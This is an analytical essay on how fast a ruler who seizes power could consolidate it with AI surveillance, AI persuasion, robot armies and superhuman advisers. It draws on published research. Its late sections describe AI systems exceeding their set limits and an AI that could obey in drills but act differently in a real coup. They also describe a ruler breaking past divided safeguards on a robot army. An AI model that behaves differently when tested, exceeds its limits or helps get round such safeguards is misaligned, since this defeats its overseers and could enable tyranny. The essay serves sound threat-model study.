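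Iran came closer to collapse. Its government installed AI cameras to catch women who didn't cover their hair, but many women kept defying the rule. In January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The cameras neither prevented the uprising nor ended it, so the regime still depended on men who were willing to shoot.

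On this account, surveillance gets part of its power from people's belief that the cameras see everything. They may stop obeying when they discover that the cameras miss things. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the Covid health codes of angry bank customers red so that they couldn't travel to a protest. People who heard about it learned that the system served local officials as well as public health. A new ruler would benefit from the belief in complete surveillance at first, before people had seen his systems fail.

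How long a regime takes to silence people may depend on how those people respond early on. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which each person weighs the wish to speak against the punishment for speaking, while the authorities adjust their policy to limit both dissent and the burden of punishing it. For any population in the model, some policy would silence all dissent. But authorities that start out moderate and tighten the rules gradually may take a long time to reach that policy, or may never reach it, if people are willing to accept punishment at the beginning. A usurper who starts with mass arrests would skip this gradual tightening but take on a heavier burden at the start.

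### Whether AI could talk people round

A ruler might use AI to persuade people as well as to watch them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far of how well AI persuades. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a human or an AI that tried to change their minds. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. The debaters who took part had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, researched the issues for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000.

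| Who tried to persuade | Average shift compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it down and shortened its messages to match, its advantage over the coached debaters vanished. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

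In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

Most of this wore off. Five to ten months later, among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. These results show that AI can move opinions a good deal in one conversation and leave a small trace for months, but not that it can create a lasting belief in a ruler. The participants were paid volunteers discussing policies that the debaters had picked as easiest to argue for, not people with a personal grievance against a ruler, such as a brother in prison.

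Repetition might make up for the fading, though nobody has tested that. Suppose the example country has 70 million adults and the ruler wants each of them to have a 14-minute conversation every month. That would take around 100,000 full-time canvassers, or software holding about 22,000 conversations at once. The computing is affordable, but most people wouldn't choose to spend the time. The ruler could make the conversations compulsory, but then people would have good reason to pretend he had convinced them, and he couldn't tell from their answers whether he had.

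The ruler could also influence opinion less directly, through chatbots. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say by shaping the web* reports on research in which small changes to a chatbot's training data systematically altered its answers to the same political question. If he changed training data this way, people who asked the chatbot about the news would get his version without anyone appearing to persuade them.

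Evidence from Germany suggests that propaganda can work fast on some people. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), by Maja Adena and colleagues, compared districts with better and worse radio reception. While the democratic government controlled the radio, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could hear it. After Hitler became chancellor, this effect reversed within the five-week election campaign, and radio later helped the party recruit members. But anti-Semitic broadcasts worked best where anti-Semitism already had a long history, and had the opposite effect where it didn't. AI could tailor propaganda to each listener, so it might avoid some of that backlash.

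### Rulers who lasted without it

The sceptical argument assumes that a ruler needs legitimacy to be safe. The political scientist Adam Przeworski disputed this assumption in 1986, arguing that a regime lasts as long as people see no better alternative within reach, whatever they think of its right to rule.

Syria under Hafez al-Assad, who took power in 1970 and ruled until he died in 2000, is a good example. Lisa Wedeen's *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999) describes a cult in which officials praised him as, among other things, the country's "premier pharmacist". Hardly anybody believed it, but Wedeen argues that the cult worked anyway, because people who see their neighbours repeating absurd praise conclude that they would be alone if they resisted. In Kuran's terms, the false praise kept each person's estimate of open opposition below the threshold at which they would join it.

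Hafez al-Assad was slow to secure his rule. An Islamist revolt lasted until 1982, when his army destroyed much of the city of Hama, and his own brother tried to take over in 1984. He spent some of that time fighting people who had never accepted his rule. His son Bashar inherited the regime, which collapsed within two weeks in late 2024 as rebels advanced on Damascus and many soldiers left their posts. The war had exhausted the army by then, and the regime's foreign allies were busy elsewhere, but it also seems that few soldiers thought the government was worth dying for.

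The sceptics are therefore right that surveillance doesn't produce legitimacy, but a ruler doesn't have to win people's belief in his right to rule before his hold is safe. Lack of legitimacy mostly makes consolidation more expensive, because he needs more inspectors, guards and bribes, and it leaves him more exposed to a sudden collapse.

A lack of legitimacy can also cause real delay if it extends to the ruler's enforcers. Replacing a distrusted tenth of the example country's soldiers and police would take about a year's output of humanoids at the 2026 rate. If half of them think he has no right to give them orders, he needs 265,000 machines, which would take more than five years to produce. At 1.5 million robots a year, replacing a tenth would take about two weeks and replacing half about two months. How long a lack of legitimacy delays him therefore depends largely on how many robots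 are available when he takes power.

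## Whether superhuman AI would remove these delays

Denain and Rivière assumed that ordinary people would run the robot factories, and nearly all the other evidence on consolidation comes from regimes with weak AI or none. Superhuman AI would be better than the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work, including planning, engineering and persuasion. Nobody has built it, so we have no record of what it does for a ruler. But some of the delays come mostly from thinking, which it could do very quickly, while others come from building things or waiting for people to make up their minds.

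### Five limits on what intelligence can do

An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), uses this example to ask how much more intelligence would help with a given task, and how soon. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and lists five things that would still hold them back:

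1. The speed of the outside world. Cells grow and people reply at their own pace, and when each experiment depends on the last one, the waits add up.
2. Missing data. Physicists can't choose between some of their theories until a particle accelerator gives them better measurements.
3. Complexity. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
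4. Constraints from people, such as laws, habits and the harm that a faster method would do to others.
5. Physical laws.

Amodei expects these limits to constrain AI heavily at first and less as it finds ways around them, except for physical laws, which it can never get around. He was writing about medicine, poverty and democracy, not about how a dictator secures power, and the fourth limit works differently for a dictator. Amodei writes that an AI that shared human values would not want to break laws or hurt people. A usurper has already broken the law and is willing to hurt people, so he escapes part of this limit if his AI cooperates.

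The delays can be sorted by what mainly sets their length:

| Delay | What sets its length | What superhuman AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining databases | Thinking and software work | Most of the work, in days or weeks | Facts that nobody recorded |
| Checking lists of suspects | Thinking and software work | Read every file on every name | Opponents who left no trace |
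| Building and installing robots | Physical construction | Improve designs and plan the work | Time to build factories and make parts |
| Elite bargains | Other people's choices | Spot plots and find better offers | Allies who don't trust the ruler |
| Essential workers | Other people's choices, then construction | Take over the office jobs | Line crews, until robots can replace them |
| Legitimacy | Other people's choices | Write more persuasive propaganda | People who only pretend to agree |
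| Sanctions | Foreign governments' choices, then construction | Find suppliers and design substitutes | Missing chips and parts, until the country can make them |

The first two delays would shrink the most. The AI translation of Bun in eleven days suggests how fast software work could go, and an AI that could read every file on every suspect would remove much of the drudgery that led officials in Xinjiang to fake their checks. But it couldn't supply a birth date that no clerk had written down. The delays from essential workers and sanctions arise because the ruler depends on other people's choices. He does so only until he has built machines to replace those people, so these delays also depend on the speed of construction.

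Each further gain in intelligence might also help less than the last. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since further improvement hardly matters once the ball is nearly round. Chollet allows that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory. If he is right, superhuman AI would help a ruler a great deal with tasks that involve reading a lot quickly, such as searching a hundred million records, but much less with predicting what one general will do next week.

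### Why new technology spreads slowly

The best-known argument that AI will change societies slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product, deciding to use the product, and spreading its use through society. They argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and they expect the largest effects to take decades.

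Electricity is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Developers couldn't let them learn by crashing, as a chess program can learn by losing millions of games in a few hours. A system may be able to do a task long before anyone can depend on it, a problem Narayanan and Kapoor call the "capability-reliability gap".

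"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that adoption figures overstate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. According to the newsletter of the same name, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. These figures predate the much more capable systems of 2026.

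A dictator could remove some of these delays. He can cancel safety rules and liability, and he may accept accidents that would bankrupt a car company, though every accident risks making enemies. But reorganisation would still take time. A police force with robots needs new shifts, new chains of command and officers who know when to trust a machine, and it has to work these out by trial and error. Much of what experienced officers know is unwritten, and they may not want to teach it to their replacements.

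The essay is a weaker guide to superhuman AI in a dictator's hands than to AI in a hospital or bank. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, notes that the essay's account of how people and AI would divide the work does not apply to "superintelligent" AI, an idea Narayanan and Kapoor regard as incoherent. Their reply to people who believe in it is that many limits on AI lie outside the AI, so it couldn't overcome them by improving its own design. But they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

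Much of the dispute depends on whether AI is more like a tool or a worker. People have to learn how to use a tool, and they had to redesign factories around the electric motor. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects AI that can do all human cognitive work to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers, who learn the workplace themselves. He also calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error", since nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That makes sense for the long-run history of the economy, but the question here is whether a ruler needs months or years to secure his hold, so a delay of a few years is too large to ignore.

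### Ten times the output from the same people

Two models estimate how fast physical production could grow under AI. The first is Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Davidson and Hadshar present as a rough research note. They expect industry to speed up later and more slowly than AI research, partly because companies can run millions of copies of a new AI at once but need years to build millions of robots.

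Their first stage needs no robots. Workers wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI watches what they do and tells each of them how to do it better. The estimate multiplies three gains:

| Source of the gain | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
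| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers whom AI has replaced take manual jobs |

The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. Multiplying the gains probably counts some of them twice, because top firms may do well partly by employing the best workers. The last multiplier also assumes that former accountants and lawyers would become useful on building sites fairly soon.

If robot factories and all their suppliers got the full tenfold gain, world shipments of humanoids would rise from 50,000 in 2026 to 500,000 a year. Two million would take four years instead of 40. But this stage makes a new ruler more dependent on his subjects, because he needs workers to wear the devices and follow the instructions. A strike like Myanmar's would stop the gains at once. If workers did wear the devices, he could more easily catch those who were working slowly or badly on purpose.

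### Two estimates of how fast robots could multiply

In the second stage, robots build the factories that build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly the number of robots would double at first, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control the machines.

Their preferred method compares the value of factories and equipment with what these produce in a year. In 2022 American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that output were new factories and equipment, the stock would double in

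5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years

This ignores the cost of human labour, which is very roughly half of all costs. But an automated factory can also run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar think this more than makes up for the omission. They then suppose that superhuman management would shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less. The difference between two years and one therefore comes entirely from a guess about how well superhuman AI would run a factory.

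The other method asks how quickly a robot could earn back its own cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three shifts, and is twice as productive per hour, does work worth six times that, or $240,000. A humanoid costs about $100,000 to make, so

100,000 / 240,000 = 0.42 years, or five months

That doubling time is too short, because the $100,000 includes only a small share of the factory's cost. Suppose a company spreads that cost over ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, somebody has to pay for the new factory space within one year, so this part of the cost rises tenfold. Builders would also have to finish factories in weeks, which may be impossible with current technology. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. Replacing expensive human engineers with cheap AI shortens it to about a year or less.

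The research note's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each, at times, doubled about every two years. A one-year doubling time would be faster than all of these, and it would have to apply to the factories and power stations as well as the robots.

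### How an automated economy could double every year

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure in a different way. He uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The aluminium entry, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into it. From these tables and figures for each industry's equipment, he calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if robots did all the work.

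A simplified example shows why that rate is so much higher than today's. Suppose a country has machines worth 100, which make goods worth 100 a year, and machines worth 10 wear out each year. If people consume 80, the remaining 20 replaces the worn-out machines and adds new ones worth 10, so the stock doubles in about seven years. If people consume nothing, the stock grows by 90 and nearly doubles in one year. No country does this now, partly because it would have no workers for the extra machines, but once robots do the work, a country can build more robots to run them.

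Binder finds that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its output roughly every year. With construction times included, doubling would still take well under two years, and an economy that reinvested only half its output would need 20 months. He assumes no new technology and no superhuman AI, and either could make growth faster.

But these rates apply only once the economy is automated. Binder expects total production to take several years to double from today's level, because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would follow a similar schedule, growing from almost nothing to tens of millions of machines within a few years. For a ruler who starts with an economy that still depends on human labor,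 these first years matter more than the yearly doubling that comes later.

The ruler also has expenses that Binder's investors don't. Putting everything into factories would mean cutting living standards and payments to supporters just when a new dictator most needs both. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that such growth is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. A dictator can at least order investment that markets might not make. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have an advantage in this kind of growth. That advantage would belong mainly to established regimes, because a ruler whose ministries ignore him can't direct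 the economy.

### When machines can do all but one task in twenty

Machines might take over some of the work last, or never. Binder argues that this would limit growth much less than one might think. Suppose a car takes 20 hours of labour to build, and people have to do one of those hours. Once machines do the other 19, the same workers can help build 20 times as many cars, so output can rise twentyfold before the country runs short of people. Amdahl's law gives the same figure when technology makes 95% of the work instant. Binder expects that somebody will have automated the last task by then.

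Automation would help the ruler a great deal with police work. If robots could do 95% of the work of the example country's two million enforcers, he would need only 100,000 human officers, fewer than the 230,000 the country already has.

The argument holds only if people can move to the task that remains. A clerk replaced by AI would need years of training to repair power lines. If the remaining task is to drag neighbours out of their homes, the regime may not find enough people willing to do it, and automating the paperwork wouldn't change that. Each of those 100,000 officers would also matter as much as 20 do in an ordinary force, so even a small mutiny would be serious.

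### From 200,000 robots to two million

Suppose the example country already has 200,000 enforcement robots when the ruler takes power, and he wants two million, one for each enforcer. This tenfold increase takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. That is 40 months at one doubling a year, or 10 months at one a quarter.

| Robots when the ruler takes power | Doublings needed | Months if they double every two years | Every year | Every quarter |
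|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6.6 | 159 | 80 | 20 |
| 200,000 | 3.3 | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 24 | 12 | 3 |
| 2,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither model has robots doubling every quarter at the start, but Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up because robots become cheaper as factories gain experience. Using figures from other industries, they estimate that the number of robots has to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. In the fastest case, where the growth rate doubles every time the number of robots does, the first doubling takes 12 months, the second six and the third three, and the ruler has his two million robots after about 21 months. If the growth rate doubles only after five doublings, the speed-up comes too late to help him, and he waits the full 40 months.

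On the forecast with human managers, it would take two and a half years to go from making 200,000 humanoids a year to having built two million. This is shorter than 40 months because the forecast covers world output from a small industry that can take car plants, gearboxes and engineers from the rest of the economy, while the models of doubling describe machines that eventually have to reproduce everything they depend on, including power stations and mines. A ruler with a large car industry, or access to one abroad, could therefore do better than 40 months at first, while a small country under sanctions might do worse, however capable its AI.

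### Splitting the generals

Superhuman AI might help a ruler more by giving political advice than by running factories. Suppose five generals each command part of the army, a coup needs three of them, and each is as likely to join as not. If they decide independently, at least three will join half the time. If the ruler can ensure that two stay out, the other three must all join, and the chance falls to 12.5% (0.5³). By the earlier calculation, a general who expects to lose his job rebels only if the chance of success is above 29%, so at 12.5% even the ruler's enemies would probably not rebel.

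A good AI adviser could help the ruler choose the two. It might notice which generals hate each other, which one is in debt, and which one cares more about his son's career than his own. People have always done this kind of work, but an AI that could read every call and bank transfer would have far more information. It could draft all five offers in a minute, and the ruler could demand answers by morning. People sometimes act quickly, as Musharraf's supporters did when they took control within a day, but the ruler still couldn't be sure of the answers.

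Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at two skills that matter for consolidating power: forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits both, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason to expect that evolution brought humans anywhere near the limit of either skill. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter that human ability comes more from tools, including AI, than from biology, and that better data does improve forecasts. A ruler who taps his generals' phones has much better data than an ordinary forecaster, so his AI could be very useful even if their prediction is right.

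Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues have partly contradicted the prediction about persuasion. AI changed opinions more than professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, and it also raised more money for charity. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that persuading people to give up a small bonus is a poor test, because people often give to charity anyway. A general who hands over his regiment may be risking his life. The ruler's AI would have to convince him that this was in his interest, and he would know that the message came from the ruler.

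A better offer has a similar problem, because the ruler can break his promise once the general has disarmed, however cleverly it is worded. In principle, AI could help. The two sides could give the keys of a machine army to a system that carries out only what they have agreed, such as locking the ruler out if he arrests a general without cause. But each side would first have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the system. Agreeing on terms would also be hard. In a comment on the Forethought podcast, a reader points out that superhuman AI could probably learn what it takes to make a table without asking the carpenter, but would have much more difficulty learning what pay the carpenter would accept. Generals have even more reason than the carpenter to hide what they would accept.

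All this assumes that the ruler has the best AI to himself. If the generals have AI advisers as good as his, each can ask his own what will happen to him after the other four have settled, and the ruler loses most of his advantage. Ordinary people might have such advisers too. Amodei hopes every dissident's phone will have a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. People could use it to learn how many others share their discontent, which is what a dictator most needs to hide. The ruler would have to cut off the opposition's access without cutting off his own officials and factories.

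Foreign governments are further out of the ruler's reach. He can't tap all their phones or arrest their ministers, and the strongest will have their own AI. His AI could find new middlemen to get around sanctions, or work out which neighbour would drop its sanctions in exchange for cheap gas. Otherwise he has to make the missing goods at home. Binder thinks many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous automated industry, but the ruler would need chips and machine tools to start one, and sanctions would stop him from buying them.

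### Whether the ruler's AI would obey

A ruler gains little from superhuman AI if he can't rely on it. In a paper on evaluating AI agents, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors suggest that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. In 2026 OpenAI halted training runs and shelved a planned release after its systems had gone beyond the limits set for them. A frightened ruler in the same position would have more at stake, and would have to choose between losing time to repair the AI and relying on a guard that may not obey him.

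Random mistakes by robot guards would be easier for a regime to tolerate than mistakes they all make at once. If 10,000 robots each receive ten orders a day and carry out 99.9% of them correctly, there are 100 failures a day, most of them no worse than a gate left open. But the robots run the same software, so one flaw could make all of them fail simultaneously, which seldom happens with human guards.

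Testing for routine faults would be quick. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, a common statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below 3/n. The ruler would need 30,000 trials without a mistake to have that confidence in an error rate below one in 10,000, and his 10,000 guards could run that many in a morning. Testing what they would do in a real coup, when somebody with valid credentials orders them to arrest him, is much harder. He can stage drills, but an AI that can tell a drill from a real coup might refuse the order in every drill and still obey it in a coup.

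The new ruler also needs an AI that will harm anyone he names but never him. An AI that follows the law would refuse many of his orders, and one that follows no rules might turn on him. Nobody knows how hard it would be to build the system he needs, and he would have to trust the engineers who told him they had built it.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will spread quickly but are optimistic that people can keep it under control. They recommend methods that engineers already use, such as audits, automatic shut-offs and giving each user only the access their job requires. These methods might also work for a dictator, but they divide control among auditors, operators and overseers, and a dictator who trusts none of them wants sole control. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, either most of the benefit of automation disappears or the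 approval becomes a formality.

### If the machines are already there

A new regime does not have to wait for robots if an earlier government has already built them, as in most of the military routes to a coup that Forethought describes. Much of the sceptic's evidence about factories, gearboxes and installation is then irrelevant.

A sceptic has to concede the point about construction, but can still give some reasons for delay. A country with an automated army may still depend on human line crews and doctors, and its robots may be built for war, with weapons but no hands for making arrests. A new ruler could change the robots' behaviour with a software update, but he couldn't give them hands. The old government's safeguards could also slow him down. He might need only a few days if it had left one master key, but if it had bought its robots from several suppliers and divided the keys among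 several people, he would have to break or bargain his way past each of them.

The objection also changes when the sceptical case applies. Binder expects several years to pass between the arrival of AI that can do all human cognitive work and the first doubling of total output. During those years, parliaments, generals and unions would know the machines were coming, and they could demand safeguards while governments still needed soldiers and taxpayers. If they didn't, a ruler who took power at the end of that period might consolidate very quickly, and whatever slowed earlier consolidations would offer little protection. Binder compares such a state to one that lives on oil money and can ignore its people.

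### If stopping rivals is enough

The other serious objection is that the sceptic overestimates what a ruler needs to consolidate his rule. He needs only to ensure that his rivals can't win, not to have honest tax returns, a policeman in every village or a majority that sincerely supports him. If 10,000 robots added to his loyal guards are enough to deter the generals, he doesn't need most of the two million enforcers, and the world could build those robots in weeks.

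The figures on how dictators fall support this. Among dictators who fell in their first five years, 78% were removed by coups. Suppose a new ruler runs a 20% risk of removal each year, and coups account for the same share of that risk. A guard that stopped every coup and changed nothing else would cut the risk to 4.4% a year (20% × 0.22) and raise his chance of lasting ten years from 11% to 64%.

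Other things would probably change too. Generals who can't take the palace might back an uprising, or take their troops to a province and start a war. The guard might also turn on the ruler. But even if the remaining risk doubled to 8.8% a year, he would have a 40% chance of lasting ten years, nearly four times his earlier chance.

The sceptic's best answer is that a ruler can survive without consolidating power. Myanmar's generals have held the capital since their coup, but nearly six years later they are still fighting armed groups for territory. A few thousand robots around the government buildings wouldn't have taken that territory back. But a small guard might be nearly all a ruler needs in a country where the opposition has no weapons, no mountains to retreat to and no neighbour willing to supply it.
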